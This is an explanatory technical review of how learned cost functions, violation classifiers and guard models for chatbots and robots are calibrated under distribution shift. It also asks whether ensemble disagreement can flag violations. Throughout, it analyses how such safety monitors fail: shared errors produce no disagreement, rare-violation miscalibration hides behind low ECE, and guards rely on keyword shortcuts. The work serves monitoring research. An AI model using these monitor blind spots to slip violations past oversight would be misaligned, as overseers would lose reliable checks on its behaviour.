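# Calibration of learned cost and constraint functions under distribution shift

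## What learned cost functions are and what calibration means for them

A learned cost function is a model that scores whether a state, an action or a piece of text breaks a rule, which it learns from labelled examples. Developers use these models when nobody can write the rule down. For example, people can recognise a dangerous driving scene or a harmful answer, but they cannot list in advance every image or sentence that would count. Developers use the score to steer an AI system during training or to block some of its actions afterwards. The model's mistakes matter most when conditions differ from those in the training data, and finding them requires new labels, which take time and money to collect. A common, cheaper substitute is to train several copies of the model and measure how much they disagree.

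Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, trained a simulated robot in Safety Gym, a set of robot tasks from OpenAI. The robot must drive to a goal without entering hazard zones or touching vases, but it has no formula for what is forbidden. It receives a cost of 1 at each step on which it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and a classifier learns from these signals which states carry a cost.

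A chatbot's cost function can be learned from human judgments. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label question-and-answer pairs as safe only if they posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these labels, and from rankings of which of two answers was more harmful, they trained a cost model whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this cost model for its harm signal.

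The term *violation model* covers the robot's classifier, the chatbot's cost model, and guard models, which filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), guard models mostly estimate the probability that a text is unsafe.

A violation model only approximates a rule, so it can misjudge whether a reply breaks it. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) describe a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. The reply says that nobody can do it without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. People label this reply safe, but the *Safe RLHF* cost model scores it 0.80, which is on the unsafe side. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to keywords. They picked the examples and propose a rival cost model, so the case shows that this kind of error occurs but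 not how common it is.

### The constrained decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step *t* an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward and a cost. A policy π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and the task is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

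Here $J_r$ is the expected accumulated reward, $J_c$ the expected accumulated cost, and *d* the cost budget. If each violation costs 1, $J_c$ is the expected number of violations in an episode. A budget of 10 in an episode of 1,000 steps therefore allows violations in 1% of actions on average. A violation rate needs a stated unit, because 1% of actions could mean ten violations in every episode or a hundred in one episode out of ten.

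The budget holds only on average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within it and still take isolated unsafe actions. Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint for every response, then relaxed it to an expectation because the stricter version is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Their cost is also a score with no upper limit, so its average is not the rate of unsafe replies. For example, ninety-nine replies at −1 and one at +50 average −0.49, which looks safe.

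A learned cost adds a further gap. The agent now keeps the *predicted* cost under budget, and the true cost can be higher.

### What the members of an ensemble predict

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task that differ in their random starting point, their data or their pretraining. Disagreement is the spread of their predictions on one input, or the share of inputs on which two members give different verdicts. Its meaning depends on what the members predict, and papers on safe agents use at least three prediction targets.

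If the members are violation models, their predictions disagree about whether a given state or reply breaks the rule. This case relates most closely to violation rates.

The members can also be dynamics models, which predict where the agent will be after its next action. Liu and colleagues trained four or five such networks and read their spread as a measure of missing knowledge. Their planner runs each candidate sequence of actions through all the networks and counts the worst predicted cost. But one classifier judges all the predicted states. If it has wrongly learned that some hazard is harmless, every predicted route through that hazard comes out as safe, whether the networks agree about the route or not. (The classifier does combine 400 decision trees. They correct one another in sequence instead of each answering the same question, so their spread is not disagreement in the sense used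 here.)

The remaining target is the cost critic, an estimate of all the cost still to come. *SGPC* (2026) writes the quantity it estimates as

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big],$$

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later costs less weight. Critics can differ over where the action leads, over what the agent will do afterwards, or over which of those later states carry a cost. Their spread lumps all of this together.

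Much of the evidence about disagreement comes from another kind of ensemble, made of reward models, which score outputs by how much people would prefer them. Results from one kind of ensemble may carry over to another, but each case needs its own argument.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Ensembles aim at *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could remove. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes or labels and stays however much data there is. A reply in a language missing from the training labels raises epistemic uncertainty. A tasteless joke on which annotators split evenly raises aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for reward models, gives the standard split of the total variance of a label *Y* on an input *X*, with θ standing for the parameters of the model:

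$$\mathrm{Var}[Y|X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y|X;\theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y|X;\theta]\big].$$

The left-hand term of the sum is the epistemic variance and the right-hand term is the aleatoric variance. If two violation models both predict a 0.5 chance of a violation, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one predicts 0 and the other 1, the total is again 0.25, but all of it is epistemic because their predictions differ.

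The division between the two depends on assumptions. *RewardUQ* assumes that people's choices are random but the reward behind them is not, while other work it cites treats the reward as noisy too. A more serious limit is that the epistemic term measures only differences between members. If every member had learned the same keyword habit from the same labels, they would all score the lockpicking reply as unsafe, and the term would be near zero. The part of the error common to all members is called their *shared error*.

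### Kinds of shift

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the rule linking input to outcome stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The pixels showing a pedestrian differ at night, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

Under *concept shift*, the rule changes even if the inputs look the same. If a company decides that its chatbot may no longer give advice on drug doses, some replies that were acceptable last week are now violations.

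*Policy-induced shift* is a change in inputs caused by the agent's own optimisation. As Dai and colleagues trained their chatbot against the cost model, its answers became less like those the crowdworkers had labelled. In each of three rounds, they collected new answers from the current chatbot, had them labelled and trained a new cost model. By the second round, the chatbot responded safely to most of the original safety prompts, and researchers had to attack it by hand to find prompts that still exposed failures.

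The last term refers to a cause of shift, while covariate and concept shift are forms of it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar distinction and notes that deploying a model can cause either form. Usage varies, though, and *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not count policy updates as a shift. That makes sense for measuring how robust a policy is to external changes. But a violation model takes the policy's outputs as its inputs, so a policy update is an external change for that model.

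### What "disagreement tracks violations" can mean

The phrase covers three claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that cases with high disagreement are more often errors than cases with low disagreement. This ranking is enough to decide what a human should review first. A stronger claim is that the level of disagreement matches the rate of errors or violations, so 2% disagreement means a 2% rate. A third claim is that disagreement rises noticeably when the violation rate rises, which would let it serve as an alarm. An alarm can work even if the level of disagreement is off from the violation rate by a factor of ten, as long as it rises when the violation rate does. A good ranking does not guarantee a working alarm, because all ensemble members may pass the new violations as safe.

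A score can have accurate levels but rank cases poorly, or the reverse, and this is easiest to see in the confidence of single models. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a classifier can in principle be right on 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 without indicating which ones. Hu (2026) shows this for content moderation in *Safety-Flag*, using about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Hu rescaled each general-purpose model's confidence by a single number. This cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the order of the items, so the value of human review did not change either. Before rescaling, OLMo-2-7B had a lower calibration error than Gemma-2-9B (0.127 against 0.168), but after a human took over the less confident half of the items, OLMo was wrong on 24.7%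 of the rest and Gemma on 8.4%.

Disagreement can, at best, help estimate how often the violation model is wrong. Even a perfect estimate of the error rate doesn't determine the violation rate, which also depends on how the errors split between false alarms and misses. The number of true violations equals the number of flagged cases, minus false alarms, plus misses. If a model flags 60 actions and makes 40 errors, there were 100 violations if all the errors are misses, but 20 if all are false alarms. This split varies a lot between models. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

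### Calibration error when violations are rare

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives a simple case: if a classifier makes ten predictions with confidence 0.7 and seven are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. The most common summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the *N* predictions into groups of similar value, called bins, and averages the gaps:

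$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } b - \text{mean prediction in } b\,\big|.$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 actions, 100 are violations. A violation model scores 60 of the violations at 0.99 and every other action, including the remaining 40 violations, at 0.001.

| Group | Actions | Mean prediction | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
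| Scored 0.99 | 60 | 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.00006 |
| Scored 0.001 | 9,940 | 0.001 | 0.00402 | 0.00302 | 0.00301 |

The ECE looks excellent at about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model understates the violation rate by almost a third. Its mean prediction over all actions is 0.69%, while the true rate is 1%, so an agent with a budget of 0.7% would appear to stay within it. The model also misses 40% of all violations. It fails the weakest form of calibration, "calibration-in-the-large", which *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) defines as a mean prediction equal to the overall event rate.

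ECE measures absolute gaps, so it can miss large relative errors. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) compares a prediction of 0.49 where the true frequency is 0.50 with a prediction of 0.0001 where it is 0.01. The gaps are almost the same, 0.01 and 0.0099, but the second prediction is too low by a factor of 100. When violations are rare, the predictions and true frequencies are all small, so the gaps between them are small too. Pooling makes this problem worse because safe actions receive nearly all the weight.

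Shift does not necessarily make the problem visible. Suppose that another 100 of the 10,000 actions become violations and the model scores these at 0.001 as well. The true rate has doubled to 2%, and the model now misses 70% of violations, but its mean prediction is still 0.69% and the ECE rises only to 0.013. Matsubara and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation. A model fitted to data with 1% positives and tested on data with 2% had an ECE of 0.0139. A model fitted and tested on evenly balanced data, with no shift, had an ECE of 0.0138 from sampling noise alone. These two figures are too close to identify which model was miscalibrated.

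Other summary figures can also hide miscalibration when violations are rare. The maximum calibration error, which Matsubara and colleagues compute for comparison, is the largest gap in any group instead of the average. In the worked example it is 0.01 and comes from the 60 violations the model caught. Accuracy can hide the problem too, because a model that calls every action safe is right 99% of the time. Rarity can also make calibration worse. In the simulations in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), classifiers became more miscalibrated as the rare class got rarer, with predicted probabilities that were too high.

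Measuring calibration on the true violations alone exposes the problem. In the worked example, the average score of the 100 violations is 0.59 where it should be 1, a gap of 0.41 instead of 0.003. Hu reports calibration error separately for harmful and benign items, and OLMo, the best of the five ranked models on the pooled figure, has an error of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. Half the items in that data were harmful. In most deployments the harmful share would be much smaller, and the pooled figure would reflect the error on harmful items even less.

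The miss rate is the share of true violations that the model fails to flag, so measuring it requires finding the violations the model passed as well as those it flagged. In the worked example, 40 of the 9,940 unflagged actions are violations, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of those actions at random would expect to find about four.

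## How violation models are trained and how they fare in new settings

Developers train violation models on labels for single states or whole episodes, on demonstrations of permitted behaviour, or on labelled text. Each kind of data leaves out certain violations, which the model then tends to miss. Ensemble members trained on the same data tend to miss the same violations.

### Labels on single states

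The simplest way to train a violation model is ordinary classification, as with the Safety Gym robot's hazard classifier. Getting enough examples of violations is hard because someone has to let the robot break the rule to produce each one.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, work with datasets that contain at most 100 unsafe steps, or none. They point out that an operator collecting data with a real robot may stop it just before a collision. The last recorded state then counts as safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a few steps later. A classifier trained on these records will treat the approach to a collision as harmless.

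Their remedy is to have a large language model write a cost function from a written description of the rule, with instructions to make the function stricter than the rule. The function should flag every known unsafe example, and the share of safe states it flags should fall within a preset range. If it fails either check, the language model receives the results and revises it. An ensemble of dynamics models then supplies the missing unsafe examples by simulating where the agent could go next. Xue and colleagues report improvements of over 400% in safety performance on robot tasks with only safe training data.

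Passing a check on 100 examples is weak evidence, though. A function that misses 3% of violations still has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 if the examples are independent. Repeated attempts on the same examples weaken the check further, and it does not test kinds of violation missing from the 100. Because the function is deliberately strict and marks states *near* a violation as violations, its average output will also tend to overstate the violation rate. This gives the agent a useful safety margin but would bias a monitor.

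### Inference from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a rule from demonstrations by an expert who obeys it, a reward function that describes the task, and a simulator, so it needs no labelled violations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with two bridges. The shortest way to the goal crosses the lower bridge, but a lion occupies it, so the expert takes the longer way over the upper one. An agent that knows the reward can infer from this choice that the lower bridge is forbidden, even if it knows nothing about lions.

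The method fits a network ζ(s, a) whose output is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. It assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(\tau)\big)\prod_t \zeta(s_t, a_t),$$

where r(τ) is the total reward, β describes how consistently the expert pursues reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Making the demonstrations as likely as possible leads to the gradient

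$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\tau)\big],$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and ζ(τ) for the product over all steps. Training alternates between two steps. An agent learns to collect as much reward as the current ζ allows. The update then raises ζ on what the expert did and lowers it on what the agent did, and the two effects cancel where both behave alike. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to explain the demonstrations.

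This gradient pushes ζ down only where the agent goes more often than the expert. If a forbidden area offers no reward in the training task, the agent has no reason to go there, so the network may not learn to forbid it. The error would show up in a later task that does offer a reward there. The network can also forbid something that is allowed if the reward function leaves out something the expert cares about. For example, if the expert likes smooth roads and the reward ignores them, the network may learn that rough roads are forbidden.

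Demonstrations can also contain violations, which training then treats as permitted behaviour. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) mixed random actions into their experts' behaviour to produce datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. The trained agents violated the rule more often as this share rose. Anwar and colleagues' method held up best of the four tested, but it too became much worse at 80%.

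### Labels on whole episodes

It is often easier to judge a whole episode than each of its steps. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assume only one label per trajectory, safe or unsafe, and no knowledge of the costs or the budget behind it. Their model estimates the probability that the trajectory is still safe after each step, and scores each step by how much it lowers that probability:

$$\hat P(\text{safe} \mid \tau) = \prod_t \hat P^\Delta_t, \qquad \hat P^\Delta_t = \frac{\hat P(\text{safe up to and including step } t)}{\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}.$$

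Suppose the estimates after three steps are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.49. The step scores are then about 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. The agent treats the logarithms of these scores as costs.

Low and Kumar tested this on twelve simulated control tasks, using a script instead of a human to apply the labels. The true budget was 25 violations per episode, and the agents' average true cost stayed below it in every task. Among the eight tasks in their main table, the average came closest to the budget for a walking robot, at 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9 across eight training runs, so some runs probably exceeded the budget. A simpler model that estimated the costs and the budget separately did much worse, averaging a true cost of 284 on a hopping robot. The labels cannot determine both, because adding the same constant to the estimated budget and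 the estimated total cost leaves every predicted label unchanged.

Models trained on episode labels typically assign cost to the wrong steps. The inferred cost usually peaks when the running total of violations reaches 25 or within the next five steps, even though the 25th violation was no worse than the 24 before it. A model can therefore classify episodes well but estimate the violation rate per step poorly. Its classifications also depend on the budget used to label the episodes. If an operator lowered the budget to 10, many episodes labelled "safe" would become unsafe, which is a concept shift.

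Policy-induced shift affects this route too. As the agent's behaviour changed, Low and Kumar retrained their model on newly labelled trajectories, because the old model might have misdirected the agent. To reduce labelling, they had the model predict a spread for each step's score and used it to choose which trajectories to label. This worked about as well as labelling every trajectory, which fits the idea that people can use a model's uncertainty to decide what to review. But the comparison was with full labelling, so choosing the same number of trajectories at random might have worked as well.

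### Moving a constraint to a new agent or environment

In an early transfer test, Anwar and colleagues trained a constraint network on demonstrations from a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant. The network learned the rule not to go too far backwards. They then applied this constraint to a point-like robot with a different task, moving in a large circle, and to an Ant with two legs disabled. Both agents learned to perform as well as an expert while respecting the constraint.

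Two other methods also reached zero violations, but their agents earned less reward than an agent trained without the constraint, because their learned constraints forbade too much. One of these methods had matched the main method on the original robots, but that did not predict how well it would transfer. The test also shows that an agent can reach zero violations with a badly wrong violation model if the model's errors are on the cautious side.

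The shift in this test was mild. To transfer the constraint to the point-like robot, Anwar and colleagues relearned it from the Ant's position alone, since the robots share no other measurements. This removed most of the inputs that could have differed between the robots, and the rule concerned position anyway.

Jang, Song and Park (2023) tested a harder change of setting in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*. A simulated robot carries an object on a tray and must not tilt it more than 15 degrees. The learner was trained on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested in 6,000 environments with three kinds of object, two of them new. Several earlier methods, including that of Anwar and colleagues, succeeded far less often with the new objects. In a separate test, the constraints learned by earlier methods correlated strongly with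 the original task's reward, which suggests that these constraints included parts of the task as well as the rule. Jang and colleagues instead attribute as much of the expert's behaviour as possible to the task and treat only the remainder as the constraint. Their method reached the goal without a violation in up to 89.1% of trials.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tests rules about order in time, such as "avoid blue areas until you have reached a green one". A genetic algorithm searches for a logical formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the trained agents' trajectories break. In one task, a gripper has to insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping contact with it. The training holes tilted by at most 10 degrees either way, and the test holes by 45 or 90. A new agent learned to obey the old constraint in each new environment, so the results test the constraint rather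 than an old policy. An episode counts as a violation if it contains even one bad step.

In the unseen environments, the method of Cho and colleagues had the lowest violation rate on each task, but its rate still reached 63.3% on the peg task. The five methods it was compared with all had violation rates above 85.9%, except for one method on one task, where the agent often got stuck at the start. These five include the methods of Anwar and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues, which had both done well in their own transfer tests.

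These figures reflect more than the effect of shift. Three of the rival models score each state and action separately, so they cannot represent a rule about the order in which states and actions occur, and they already had high violation rates in the training environments. All members of an ensemble of such models would share this error.

The 63.3% violation rate also combines failures caused by a wrong learned constraint with failures caused by agents not fully obeying the learned constraint. To separate the two, Cho and colleagues took an example formula for each task and examined only the trajectories that obeyed it completely. On the peg task, 11.2% of these trajectories broke the true rule, and the average over the four tasks was 7.8%. The comparison is rough because the 63.3% covers several learned formulas, but it suggests, as Cho and colleagues also suspect, that much of the violation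 rate came from agents that did not obey their constraint. Disagreement between violation models could not reveal these failures, because the models may all correctly identify an action as a violation and the agent may still take it.

### A distribution over constraints

The methods so far produce one constraint, but Liu and colleagues' benchmark study introduced a *variational* method that estimates a distribution over possible constraints. For each state and action, a network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. This distribution is over φ, the degree to which the action is permissible, and the cost is 1 − φ. Training balances how well the distribution explains the demonstrations against how far it strays from a starting assumption. A wider distribution means that the data leave more uncertainty about φ, so width serves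 as a measure of uncertainty, as disagreement between models does in an ensemble.

The benchmark's rules are simple limits on position, speed or distance. The table gives the share of trajectories with a violation in 100 test runs. The "single constraint" column gives results for the method of Anwar and colleagues.

| Environment | True rule | Single constraint | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
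| Half-Cheetah robot | position at least −3 | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | position at least −3 | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | position at least −0.015 | 73% | 39% |
| Walker robot | position at least −3 | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer robot | position at most 0.5 | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | at most 40 m/s | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | at least 20 m to other cars | 41% | 31% |

Using a distribution of constraints helped in six of the seven environments. Liu and colleagues attribute this to caution, since the agent has to satisfy every constraint sampled from the distribution. But violation rates reached 59% even when the environment didn't change and the rule was very simple, so a high rate after transfer may have little to do with the transfer.

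Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose how cautious to be. They interpret φ as the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe, and the Beta distribution as uncertainty about that share. In the terms of the previous section, φ describes aleatoric uncertainty and the width of the distribution describes epistemic uncertainty. For a confidence level λ, the method uses the value that φ exceeds with probability λ:

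$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) = \lambda.$$

More data loosens the constraint. A Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1 has a mean of 0.90, but φ* at 90% confidence is 0.77. With parameters 90 and 10, which correspond to about ten times as much evidence, the mean is the same and φ* rises to about 0.86.

At a confidence of 70%, the violation rate per trajectory was below 30% in four of five simulated robot environments, all but the pendulum. On the Walker robot, both the violation rate and the reward fell as the confidence level rose from 30% to 90%. Subramanian and colleagues take this as confirmation that the confidence level works as intended. But the test is one-sided. The learned constraint is supposed to be at least as strict as the true one with 70% confidence, so a method that is always far too strict would also pass.

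They also measured calibration directly, on 500 simulated trajectories, half of which were feasible. Their method had a lower ECE than the variational one in four of five environments and a similar one on the pendulum. This ECE evaluates the predicted probability that a trajectory is feasible. It does not test whether the model is wrong more often where its distribution is wide, which is the information a monitor would need. The share of violations was also far higher than in most deployments.

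Both groups tested their distributions in the environments where they had learned them. Nobody appears to have applied such a distribution to a new robot or road and checked whether it widens there, or whether violations occur where it is wide.

### Guard models for text

A guard model learns from prompts and replies labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy. Developers usually fine-tune a language model to predict the correct verdict as its next word. Lek and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts, because the model needs only enough clues to get one word right. They showed several guards a prompt piece by piece and tracked the predicted probability that it was unsafe. In their examples, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision. Guards can make a related error by judging a reply by its prompt. If harmful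 questions in the training data mostly come with harmful answers, a guard can learn to flag polite refusals to such questions.

Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, works the other way round. It asks how likely the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and how likely if it were "safe", and compares the two:

$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}).$$

The model has to account for every word and cannot rely on a telltale phrase alone. Lek and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples from two datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks held out from training. Its ECE was 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard. It was clearly better calibrated on unfamiliar text, although Lek and colleagues were evaluating their own model. The figures also do not show how much worse either guard's calibration was on unfamiliar text than on familiar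 text.

LLaDA-Guard turns *s* into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. This is reasonable for balanced test data but not for most deployments. A probability of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". If only 1% of texts are unsafe, the odds are 9 to 99, and the correct probability is about 0.08. A guard can therefore be well calibrated on a benchmark but overstate the violation rate several times over in use, even if unsafe texts look the same in both places. Correcting the probabilities requires knowing the new share of unsafe texts, which is the violation rate the monitor is meant to estimate.

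### How well calibrated single guards are

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark tests guard models and general-purpose models on the same items. The items come from seven benchmarks covering harmful replies, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, immoral actions, attempts to trick a chatbot, a broad safety taxonomy, offensive dialogue, and veiled hostility towards groups. A model must flag each item or let it pass, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to its choice.

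All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags almost everything, had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, the reverse of OLMo's pattern. Leaving out any one benchmark never changed the order of the models, so these tendencies did not depend on a single benchmark. But error rates varied with the material, and even the more balanced models raised more false alarms on the prompts that merely sound dangerous than on the offensive dialogues.

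The four dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated, but several of them missed more of the harmful items outside the kinds of harm their documentation covers. Some of these misses may occur because the guards and the benchmark follow different rules. For example, if a guard's policy does not mention immoral behaviour in general, passing an item about a broken promise is correct under that policy, even if the benchmark counts the item as harmful. An operator with the broader rule would still count it as a miss.

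Hu cites an earlier audit that tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks and also found overconfidence. Lek and colleagues cite evidence that guards are poorly calibrated when users try to trick the chatbot or when the replies come from a different chatbot. A deployed guard is likely to face both of these shifts.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

The standard repair for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a raw score *z* before turning it into a probability, and the repair divides every raw score by the same number *T*:

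$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}.$$

A *T* above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5. With *T* = 3, for example, 0.98 becomes 0.79 and 0.02 becomes 0.21. Developers choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples.

Hu's large cut in calibration error came from this kind of rescaling. Hu fitted *T* on one half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same seven benchmarks. The result shows that rescaling works when the distribution has not changed. If decisions made with 0.98 confidence were right 79% of the time before deployment and are right 60% of the time afterwards, the rescaled probability is overconfident again. Fitting *T* on six of the benchmarks and measuring the error on the seventh would be a simple test of this. Hu has published every model's decision and confidence on each item, so others could run the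 test without querying the models again.

Temperature scaling also leaves every verdict unchanged, because a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so OLMo still misses more than half of the harmful items. Further training can change how readily a model flags items. Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of that model trained to reason before it answers, raised false alarms on only 16.5% of the benign items but missed 21% of the harmful ones.

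Changing an ensemble's temperature changes the spread of its members' predictions but not the share of inputs they classify differently. If one member gives an action a 0.98 chance of being a violation and another gives it 0.02, their predictions are 0.96 apart. At temperature *T* = 3 the gap shrinks to 0.57, although neither member has been trained further. An alarm threshold for the spread of predictions is therefore valid only at the temperature for which it was set.

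## What disagreement measures and what it leaves out

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives how much of an ensemble's error shows up as disagreement. The paper studies reward models and language-model judges, but its algebra involves only scores and errors, so it also applies to violation models.

### Shared and individual error

Let *q* be the score that a perfect violation model would give an action, and $r_j$ the score from member *j* of an ensemble of *J* models. Each score splits into

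$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where *c* is the shared error on this action and $u_j$ is member *j*'s individual error. Both vary from action to action and average zero. Averaging the members' scores leaves *c* as it was, but the individual errors partly cancel:

$$\bar r - q = c + \bar u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar r - q) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Disagreement *D* is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. Since *q* and *c* are the same for every member, they drop out of this distance, and $r_j - \bar r = u_j - \bar u$. The expected disagreement is therefore

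$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (u_j - \bar u)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}(u) - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error contributes to the ensemble's error but not to its disagreement.

These formulas assume that all members score on a common scale. If one guard model outputs probabilities and another outputs raw scores, much of their spread comes from the difference in units. The formulas also assume that no member has a fixed offset of its own. If one of five members scored every action 0.2 too high, that would add 0.0064 to the disagreement. Afrin and Shihab point out that calibrating each member on the data as a whole does not remove offsets that appear only on certain prompts. Finally, the formulas assume that the individual errors are independent of one another and of *c*. If two of the five members had the same keyword habit, those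 two would share errors that the other three did not.

Neither disagreement nor the variance of *c* reflects an error that all members share and that is the same on every action. If every member scores every action 0.1 too low, both are zero, but the estimated violation rate is 0.1 too low. Averaging over thousands of actions largely cancels errors with mean zero, but it does not reduce a constant error.

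### Two ensembles of five

The table compares two hypothetical ensembles, A and B, whose individual members are equally accurate.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance, Var(c) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Individual variance, Var(u) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Error variance of a single member | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error variance of the ensemble mean | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.008 | 0.040 |

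The members of ensemble A disagree with each other a fifth as much as those of ensemble B, but A is riskier because its mean is typically off by about 0.20, compared with 0.10 for B.

Krogh and Vedelsby's 1995 identity explains this reversal. As *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) presents it, the squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. This holds on every input, whether or not the errors are independent. The identity gives 0.05 − 0.008 = 0.042 for A and 0.05 − 0.040 = 0.010 for B. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves on a typical member. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) finds that the benefit of majority voting similarly depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the average error rate, so a large disagreement may bring little benefit if the error rate is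 larger still.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members often rises when conditions change, but usually because the individual members make more errors and become less certain. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 13 ensembles of image classifiers. The ensembles disagreed more on shifted images than on unshifted ones, but the difference almost disappeared among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. In these tests, disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

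### How many members an ensemble is worth

The *effective size* of an ensemble is the number of fully independent members whose average would be equally accurate. If ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, then

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

B has an effective size of 5. For A, ρ is 0.8 and the effective size is about 1.2, so its five members together are barely better than one. Adding more members of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25.

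The measured effective size of language model ensembles is far below the actual number of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models make rough estimates of unknown quantities, and found that 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own errors look like errors shared by all four.

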